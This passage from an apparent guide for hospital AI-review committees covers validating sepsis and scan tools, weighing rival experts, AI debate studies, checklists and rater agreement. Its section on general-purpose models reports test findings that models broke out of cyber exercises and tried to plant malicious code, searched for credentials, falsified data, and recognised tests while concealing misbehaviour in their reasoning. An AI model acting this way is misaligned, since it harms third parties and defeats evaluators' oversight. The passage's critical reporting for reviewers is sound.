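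The study shares a weakness with many tests of live systems. It counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the doctors were already seeing the model's alerts. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that later made it look correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They got an AUC of 0.89 with the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train it. The AUC stayed high when they excluded scores produced after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first order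 for lactate, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same kind of check on lactate barely changed the result. It isn't clear why the two studies differ, so a hospital that buys version 2 should repeat this check on its own patients.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1. A reviewer at any of them could start by asking which version the hospital uses.

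### What an average hides

The 285 of 300 bleeds that the tool found might consist of 250 of 255 on one scanner (98%) and 35 of 45 on the other (78%). The interval for the second scanner runs from about 64% to 88%, so even its upper end is below the hospital's limit. The overall figure of 95% would be correct but misleading for doctors who use the second scanner.

A model's overall AUC can be higher than its AUC for nearly every group that matters. Dutta and colleagues' overall AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.74 among patients whom triage nurses had put in the most urgent category, 18% of whom had sepsis, and to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Scoring a very sick patient above someone with a sprained ankle raises the overall AUC a lot, but telling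 which of the very sick patients has sepsis is much harder and much more useful.

Published files rarely allow this check. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for 903 devices on the FDA's list and found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, only 29% gave any information by sex, 23% gave any by age, and 36% reported sensitivity. The developers may have given the FDA more than it published, so the chair should ask for the results by subgroup even if the public summary omits them.

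The chair should name the groups before seeing the results. If the team looks at 20 groups, about one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance alone, and the team could waste weeks on it. For the scan tool, the two scanners, the night shift and the oldest patients would be sensible choices because there is reason to expect trouble with each.

### Tests from somewhere else, and patients left out

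Distribution shift affects sepsis models as well as scan tools. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares the model's performance at nine hospitals. Version 1 did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that would benefit most from a model that works.

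Alert thresholds also don't transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than it expected, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

The list of exclusions deserves as much attention as the results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues disclose the exclusion, and it is reasonable for testing the product as Epic recommends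 using it. But a hospital that reads only the 60% figure will expect the model to catch a larger share of its septic patients than it is likely to.

For the scan tool, the chair should ask whether the developer removed blurred scans, scans of patients who moved, or scans on which its radiologists disagreed, because scans of all three kinds will turn up on the night shift.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

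Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition behind American hospital quality reports, 0.89 with the one common in clinical research, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. A developer who ran all three could advertise the 0.94. But the research definition gave the best result on a measure that puts more weight on false alarms.

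Counting individual scores instead of patients can change a figure even more. In Wong and colleagues' study, up to 26% of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay, but sepsis followed within four hours of just 2% to 4% of the high scores. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watch list, while the second is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off a pager.

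Trying many measures also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a poor tool has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a developer who reports only the best of ten results still gives a biased picture.

The remedy is to write and date a plan before testing. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sample size they needed and set rules for their thresholds in advance, such as catching at least 80% of cases. A chair with audit experience can check whether the plan predates the first results and whether anything in the plan is missing from the report.

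### What changes for general-purpose models

Someone reviewing a chatbot or an AI agent can ask the same seven questions, but the answers are harder to get and a good score proves less.

Leakage is harder to rule out because developers train these models on vast amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests, known as benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A developer may disclose it in a system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects, in its change log, a statement that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores it now reports come from a semi-private set of puzzles that the company did not train on, so the correction doesn't undermine them.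 A reviewer should read the change log before the results and check whether the scores come from questions kept out of training.

Results also depend heavily on the instructions and tools that testers give the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, using hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the testers didn't tell the model whether the internet was off limits, it went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, the same model went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Neither figure is the model's "true" rate, so a claim based on either needs to include the instructions.

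The same card shows how much the choice of measure matters. On the health benchmark HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, behind two of OpenAI's older models. After an adjustment that penalises long answers, it scored 58.3 and came first. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adjustment, since longer answers have more chances to earn points, and it publishes both scores. Nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly, so a reviewer relying on a saved copy of the first version would have had the wrong numbers.

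An overall figure can also hide a worse result in one category. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, and an organisation that plans to give the model access to its own systems may care most about those flags.

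#### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is the most awkward problem, and it has no equivalent in a scan tool. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs of this awareness in the reasoning that Astra writes out before it answers. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum.

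One of Apollo's tests was a simulated research task in which the model, Astra, could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. By the rule of three, the second result puts the rate below about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. That limit applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. If the model behaved well because it had detected the test, 20,000 trials are no better evidence about real use than 20 would be. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

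OpenAI accepts much of this. It writes that reviewers can treat tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like tests it saw in training. In its replay of coding tasks, OpenAI also tried to work around the problem by removing every task in which either model had expressed awareness of a test. It still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, which is some evidence that Astra really behaves better. The evidence is weaker because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it.

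Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer, either. In the cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes attacked outside targets anyway. It may have done so because it thought nothing was real, in which case the 12% is too high. The institute didn't yet know whether this was the reason and was running further experiments.

Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, and it didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer's statement that it saw no misbehaviour is not enough on its own, so a reviewer should ask every developer how often its model recognised the tests and how the results changed when those runs were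 excluded.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after the card for Astra, so a committee that meets quarterly could easily approve one model based on tests of another.

### When to stop and commission a test

The chair can reject a weak file alone, but can't approve a strong one alone. The arithmetic will show that 19 out of 20 is too few. It won't show that the labels were wrong, or that an input gave away the answer in a way nobody on the team thought of. The team should stop relying on the developer's results and pay for an independent test if any of the following is true:

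- The interval includes the hospital's limit, as it does for 95 out of 100.
- The developer won't supply the result for each case, or can't show that no patient was in both sets of data.
- The test included no scans from one of the hospital's scanners, or few patients like the hospital's own.
- The developer chose the threshold or the measure after seeing the results.
- Two competent tests disagree and nobody can explain why.
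- The claim concerns what a general-purpose model will not do, and only the developer has tested it.

For the scan tool, an independent test means running the frozen version on the hospital's own scans without showing doctors the output. A statistician should first decide how many bleeds the test needs, because a good tool will often fail a small test. If the tool's true sensitivity is 95%, the lower end of the confidence interval has less than an even chance of being above 90% in a test with 100 bleeds. With 300 bleeds, the chance is nearly nine in ten. At a hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed, 300 bleeds means about 15,000 scans, so the team will probably have to use archived scans and have radiologists confirm the labels.

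An independent test of a general-purpose model needs specialists who can vary the instructions and tools, read the model's reasoning and build scenarios that it is less likely to recognise as tests. Even specialists can't yet measure how a model behaves when it is sure it isn't being tested. A committee that needs assurance about this should instead ask what the model will have access to and who could stop it.

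## Deciding which experts and which AI tools to believe

Some disputes remain that the chair can't settle with arithmetic or document requests. Suppose the hospital's second scanner builds its images with a newer method than any scanner in the developer's test. The developer's engineer says this doesn't matter, because the software converts every image to a standard form before scoring it. A university engineer paid by the hospital says the conversion leaves differences in fine texture and the tool will miss small bleeds. The chair understands both claims but can't tell which is right.

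### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can rationally choose between two experts. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and their track records.

The chair can sort the arguments into what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only someone in the field can assess, and exoteric ones, which anyone can check. "The conversion removes the differences in texture" is esoteric. "We tested this type of scanner" is exoteric, because the test report lists the scanners, so the chair should check it first. On the esoteric points, the chair can still compare how well the engineers answer each other. If the university engineer rebuts every point and the developer's engineer rebuts none, that is some sign that the university engineer knows more. But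 Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching or practice, and the developer's engineer may have answered the same question at twenty other hospitals.

The developer might then produce four more specialists who agree with its engineer. Goldman uses probability to work out whether they add anything. Let *H* be the claim that the tool works on the second scanner, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts endorsing it. Their joint endorsement should multiply the odds on *H* by

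$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

A second expert's endorsement adds no evidence if that expert would follow the first just as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Suppose the developer's engineer would endorse a tool 90% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The engineer's endorsement multiplies the odds that the tool works by 1.5. Endorsements from four colleagues who merely trust the engineer's report don't change the odds any further. An outsider who ran a separate test, and who would endorse a good tool three times as often as a bad one, would raise the multiplier to 4.5.

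General acceptance was one of the criteria that American judges understood best, but it is harder to apply than it looks. The chair should ask each supporter what they examined, because two professors at different universities who have both read only the developer's report count as one source.

Credentials are one kind of third-party appraisal. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree are vouching for the holder. A doctorate in computer vision shows that someone knows neural networks, but they may not know how a CT scanner builds an image. The hospital's medical physicist could tell the chair which engineer has worked on that problem, but the chair would then be trusting the physicist.

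On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. The university engineer could also have an interest, such as hoping to be hired for more reviews, so the chair should compare both engineers' declarations of interest. An interest is a reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong.

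Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge may later become one that anyone can check. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, if the university engineer once predicted how a similar tool would perform with a new scanner, the chair can find out whether the prediction was right. A hospital can at least write to other hospitals for such records, though Goldman concedes that laypeople can seldom get them and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look for them.

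### Anderson's criteria and Levy's objection

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. Writing about climate change in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus.

She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to people actively researching the question. A statistician who checks another field's statistics ranks in the middle. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and misrepresenting an opponent's arguments. Responsible experts share their data and methods and respond to criticism.

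Anderson's most useful warning sign for a committee is "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after someone has refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener can notice that this isn't a reply without knowing any biology. Similarly, if the university engineer shows two converted images that still look different, and the developer's engineer again says that the software standardises every image, the chair can notice that the objection hasn't been answered. The test catches only people who don't reply to the refutation, because, as Anderson acknowledges, an answer can have the form of a rational response and still be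 false.

Anderson advises laypeople to accept the view of the great majority of trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgement until such a majority exists. Climate science has thousands of papers, but there may be none on version 3 of a scan tool used with a particular type of scanner. A hospital can still suspend judgement by leaving that type of scanner out of the safety claim until somebody shows that the tool works on it.

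The main objection is that applying these criteria takes the expertise that the layperson lacks. Levy (2024) goes through Goldman's list to show this in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts. Campaigns against climate science have recruited people with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. It is also hard to judge whether experts agree too readily, because good scientists rely on one another all the time, and how much they should do so varies by field. Levy concludes that people use the criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which mainly helps those who started with good sources.

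He argues that even track records can mislead. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic was evidently able to fit them, but the car may not have needed them. A hospital could misjudge the scan tool in a similar way, because staff see the alarms that turn out to be right and may never hear about the bleeds it missed.

Levy's objection is convincing for long public controversies, in which one side may be working hard to confuse people, but it is weaker for the two engineers. A newspaper reader has to judge experts from a distance, while the hospital can make both engineers answer the same question and then run the tool to check their answers. Levy accepts that some track records are easy for anyone to read, and says that disputes involving them tend not to last. The chair's best option is therefore to turn the engineers' argument into one that an easily read track record can settle.

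### Turning the dispute into a test

The chair can do this in four steps:

1. **Get separate written answers.** Both engineers answer the same questions before seeing each other's replies. They say how sure they are and which evidence they examined themselves.
2. **Name the points of disagreement.** Each engineer reads the other's answer and marks the statements they reject. The chair turns these into a short list that both accept as accurate.
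3. **Agree on a test in advance.** Both predict the result as a number and accept in writing what each outcome would mean.
4. **Keep a record of predictions.** The hospital files each prediction with its date and the eventual result, and consults the file the next time it needs an expert.

Here the only point on the list may be whether the conversion makes images from the second scanner similar enough for the tool. Suppose the hospital has past scans from that scanner showing 100 confirmed bleeds. The developer's engineer predicts that the tool will flag about 95 of them, and the university engineer predicts about 80. They agree that 89 or more will support the developer's engineer, and 88 or fewer will support the university's. An engineer who is right about the true rate has less than a 2% chance of losing through bad luck.

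This takes fewer scans than testing the hospital's 90% limit, because 95% and 80% are easier to tell apart than 95% and 90%. But it may show which engineer to believe without showing that the tool meets the claim. A result of 89%, for example, would favour the developer's engineer but fall below the limit.

Numerical forecasts also make an engineer's record more informative. A forecast of 95 out of 100 could easily be wrong, so an engineer who keeps getting such forecasts right is probably not just lucky, whereas "it should do well" fits almost any result. If an engineer refuses to name any result that would change their mind, the chair should record that too.

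Some familiarity with the field, like the familiarity Collins gained among physicists, would help the chair see whether a proposed test avoids the real disagreement. A chair without that familiarity can ask each engineer how the other's test might give the wrong answer.

### When AI models argue in front of a non-expert

A hospital that can't find a university engineer may ask an AI model instead. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges the debate. They hoped this would let people supervise systems with more knowledge than people have. Experiments on the idea also provide some evidence of how well a layperson can choose between rival experts.

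*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. People chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. In one version, two AI models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In another, the person questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A program marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the story.

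Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

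| Experiment | Correct without help, or before it | Correct after one AI adviser | Correct after an AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate did better each time, but the results were weaker when the task was closer to a reviewer's. Khan's judges did not have the text, and the verified quotations gave them parts of it. A non-specialist reviewer usually has the text but lacks the training to assess it. Carro's experiment is closer to that situation, and its judges ended at 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the gap between the debate group's 58% and the other group's 49%. The debate group's rise from 41% to 58% is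 stronger evidence that the debate helped.

Earlier work had suggested that debate might not help everywhere. Carro and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which short debates didn't make people more accurate, and a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate didn't consistently beat asking the AI judge directly when the debaters had no private information.

A single adviser is more worrying for a hospital, because most people would use just one chatbot. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of those sessions, despite being able to ask questions. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did worse as single advisers became more persuasive, but better as debaters became more persuasive.

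Carro's experiment offers some support for having people write their answers separately. In small groups, people read a debate, gave their own answers and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy after the discussion was about 62%. Combining individual answers by vote worked about as well, so members of the hospital's team should each write down their views before the meeting. Confidence was a limited guide to accuracy, as 74% of people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right.

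#### Letting an AI model be the judge

A chair who also uses an AI model as the judge can expect mixed results. In Carro's tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model solved programming or logic problems, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic joined in, and tended to summarise the criticism as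 if it were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a tired committee could easily treat an AI critique the same way.

A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A hospital could therefore ask one model to criticise the developer's argument, then have someone check each criticism.

### AI tools that review safety cases

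In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on a task closer to the committee's work. They turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases, which include safety cases, into precise rules and included them in the instructions for four models. The models reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the reviews were fairly good, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the models sometimes invented problems or made criticisms too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

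All four models are now well behind the best available, and a current one may invent much less. Somebody still has to decide which criticisms are good, and people disagree about this. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters, some for a car's cruise control and some for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored each defeater's account of what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered.

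One defeater, that the effectiveness of the car's radar and machine learning was uncertain, could apply to almost any such car. It got a middling score for identifying what was wrong and zero for identifying where. Another defeater was specific enough for an engineer to act on. It referred to a numbered claim in the CERN case, and its objection was that the argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam.

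To measure how far the experts agreed, Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, where the experts agreed on 42 of 75 (56%) and chance would give 57%. Kappa understates agreement in a case like this, because both experts gave most of the defeaters top marks, but they still disagreed on 33 of the 75.

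Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to grade defeaters (criticisms), using those the experts had agreed on. The program matched human scores fairly well, but it could also learn any mistake that both experts made. A hospital would do better to look up the claim and evidence that each criticism cites, and to drop any that cites none.

The hospital can also test a current tool before relying on it. Someone outside the team plants ten faults in an old safety case, such as a test of the wrong software version or an unsupported claim, and counts how many the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. A tool that finds eight of the faults could save the team time if it raises three false alarms, but probably not if it raises sixty.

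Reassuring answers from an AI tool need more care than criticisms, because nobody feels a need to follow up on reassurance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an AI model's claim only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. That limit must hold whatever the model has said so far, since its answers can influence the next question. If the tool reports that a signed radiology report supports every label in the test set, for example, the chair can pick 60 cases at random and have someone read the reports. If all 60 labels have a supporting report, the rule of three puts the share of labels without one below about 5%. The chair must choose the cases, because a sample suggested by the tool would give no such guarantee.

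### When the developer supplies the tool

Some developers may offer an AI assistant that answers questions about their safety file. A chair who uses it is in the position of Rahman's judges with a single adviser, except that this adviser comes from a company with money at stake. Even without tampering, an assistant that has only the developer's documents to work from will repeat their errors and omissions. In Goldman's terms, it would then endorse the developer's claim whether or not the claim is true, so its agreement adds nothing to the developer's own word.

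The risk is greater if the product under review is itself a language model and the assistant runs on the same model. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI judges tend to favour their own answers. The assistant may also share the product's blind spots, and asking more copies of it is unlikely to help. In Carro's experiment, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that mixed models from different companies, but did not improve it in panels of seven copies. Models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

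If the AI assistant runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the review team's questions and learn which weaknesses the team suspects before the team has tested them.

The chair can still use the developer's assistant to find things in a long file, as long as someone opens each page it cites. The chair shouldn't use it to decide whether the evidence is sufficient or to write any part of the verdict. For criticism, the team should use a model from a company with no stake in the sale, running on a system the hospital controls. The report should list the model, its version and the instructions it was given. If that model and the developer's assistant disagree, the chair can look for a test, as with the two engineers.

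## Reaching a verdict: checklists, scoring rules and expert judgement

Suppose the hospital's team has finished its own test of the scan tool, and the managers want a single answer. The tool flagged 250 of 255 bleeds on the first scanner and 35 of 45 on the second. The developer's records are in good order. One defeater is still open because nobody has checked whether alerts reach the on-call phone while the hospital's network is down for maintenance.

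The team could score each finding and use a fixed formula to turn the scores into a verdict. It could work through a checklist and approve the tool if every item is ticked. Or its members could discuss the findings and make a judgement, which is what most committees will do if nobody suggests anything else.

### The case for letting a formula decide

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl started a long argument with a book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. He wanted to know how well people combine facts they already have, for example to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls a method mechanical if it reaches the decision by a set procedure, such as an equation. The clinical method relies on informal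 thought and sometimes a discussion with colleagues, so an ordinary committee meeting counts as clinical.

A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas a person may weigh a fact heavily one day and overlook it another. People also seldom learn which of their past predictions were wrong. Meehl compared the clinical method, which relies on expert judgement, to guessing the cost of a trolley of shopping by eye when the till could add it up.

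A meta-analysis published by Grove and colleagues in 2000 pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with expert judgement, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest there was little difference. Experience didn't help the experts much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview. This is a reason for concern when a committee hears a presentation from the developer.

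The case for a formula is weaker in a safety review. A good formula needs many past examples with known outcomes, but no hospital has records of hundreds of similar tools and the harm each one later caused. The team would have to invent the weights, which can go badly wrong. Suppose it scores six questions from 0 to 3 and sets the pass mark at 14 out of 18. A tool with full marks on five questions and zero for its performance on the second scanner gets 15 and passes. The team could prevent this by judging each tool by its lowest score, but then almost every tool may fail.

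Meehl also accepted that some facts fall outside any formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and he breaks his leg on Thursday, a sensible person ignores the formula. But Meehl warned that people see such exceptions far too often, so a team that overrules its own scoring should have to name the fact that justifies it.

### What happened when surgeons used a checklist

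A checklist makes sure that somebody has looked at each item, but it doesn't weigh the findings against each other. The best-known trial is in surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reports that among more than 7,600 patients, complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

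The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the change at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and that of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklists may have helped a little, but a halving like the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

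One explanation is that many Ontario teams weren't really using the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports the doubts of Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard who wrote the editorial accompanying the study. A team ordered to use the list can tick all 19 boxes without stopping to talk. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a related debate about the earlier trial. The eight hospitals improved without completing every item, so the benefit may have come from a change in how the teams worked together rather than from the list itself.

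The eight hospitals also started with nearly three times Ontario's complication rate, which left more room for improvement, though the two teams may have counted complications differently. Both teams compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in those months could have affected the results.

Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the rate across all types of surgery barely changed, from 3.13% to 2.96%.

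*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* includes a small study of urinary catheters that may be the most instructive case for people who review paperwork. After staff began using a checklist, the share of patients with a doctor's order for the catheter rose from 43% to 63%. Staff did not record a medical reason for it any more often, and the rise in appropriate use was small enough to be due to chance. The paperwork became more complete, but patients may not have benefited. The study had a high risk of bias, but this pattern is believable.

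### How often two reviewers agree

A checklist or scoring rule is of little use if the result depends on who applies it. Researchers usually test this by having two people rate the same material separately, but the share of items they agree on can be misleading.

Suppose two reviewers each answer yes or no to 100 items in the developer's file. Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10. They split on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%, which sounds good. But each said yes to 80 items in total, so if they had handed out their answers at random, they would both have said yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both said no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the measure that two experts' ratings of AI-generated criticisms scored so poorly on, is then

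$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

The low value reflects a real problem. Each reviewer raised 20 objections, but they agreed on only 10. Objections matter most in a safety review, and here, despite 80% agreement overall, replacing one reviewer with the other would change half the list of faults.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, so some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which assumes that reviewers guess only on some items. For these ratings, AC1 is 0.71. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of scientists judge whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct. The pairs agreed on 84.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. A hospital that reads about "substantial agreement" should therefore ask which measure the researchers used.

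#### Agreement on prediction models

PROBAST, published in 2019, is the closest thing to a standard questionnaire for medical prediction models. Its 20 questions cover four areas, which are the participants, the model's inputs, the outcome it predicts and the statistical analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate each area as having a low, high or unclear risk of bias, meaning a risk that the reported performance is systematically wrong. The worst-rated area normally determines the overall rating.

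Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six people rate 20 studies using only PROBAST's published instructions. The raters were epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, a mix similar to a hospital committee. Their agreement on the overall rating was barely better than chance (AC1 = 0.07). They agreed most about the outcome (0.54), because doctors have an established way to diagnose melanoma, and very little about the analysis (0.10), which takes the most judgement and statistical knowledge. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) reports similarly low agreement, with kappas of 0.04 to 0.26 for PROBAST's four areas.

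Agreement on the overall rating was high, at about 0.8, when teams that included international experts rated 760 COVID-19 prediction models. The teams had planned in advance how to handle some of the questions. But they used a third measure of agreement, which also gives higher values than kappa when most ratings are the same, and reviewers rate most prediction models as having a high risk of bias. In Kaiser's study, 34 of the 42 models were rated high risk overall and one was rated low. Letting the worst-rated area decide the overall rating makes agreement easier, but the result hardly helps a hospital choose between tools.

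Reviewers in medicine also agree more about procedure than about substance. In *Methodological Quality of Heart Failure Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, reviewers agreed most on procedural items. They agreed little (kappa 0.18) on whether researchers had allowed for bias when interpreting their results, the item on which the paper based its main criticism.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and were within one point on 97%. Most disagreements were about controls that were described in the documents but left nothing to inspect, such as a vulnerability scan that might or might not run automatically. The assessors gave doubtful cases the lower score. A hospital could adopt the same rule, because a developer can easily describe a safeguard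 it doesn't use.

### Whether training helps

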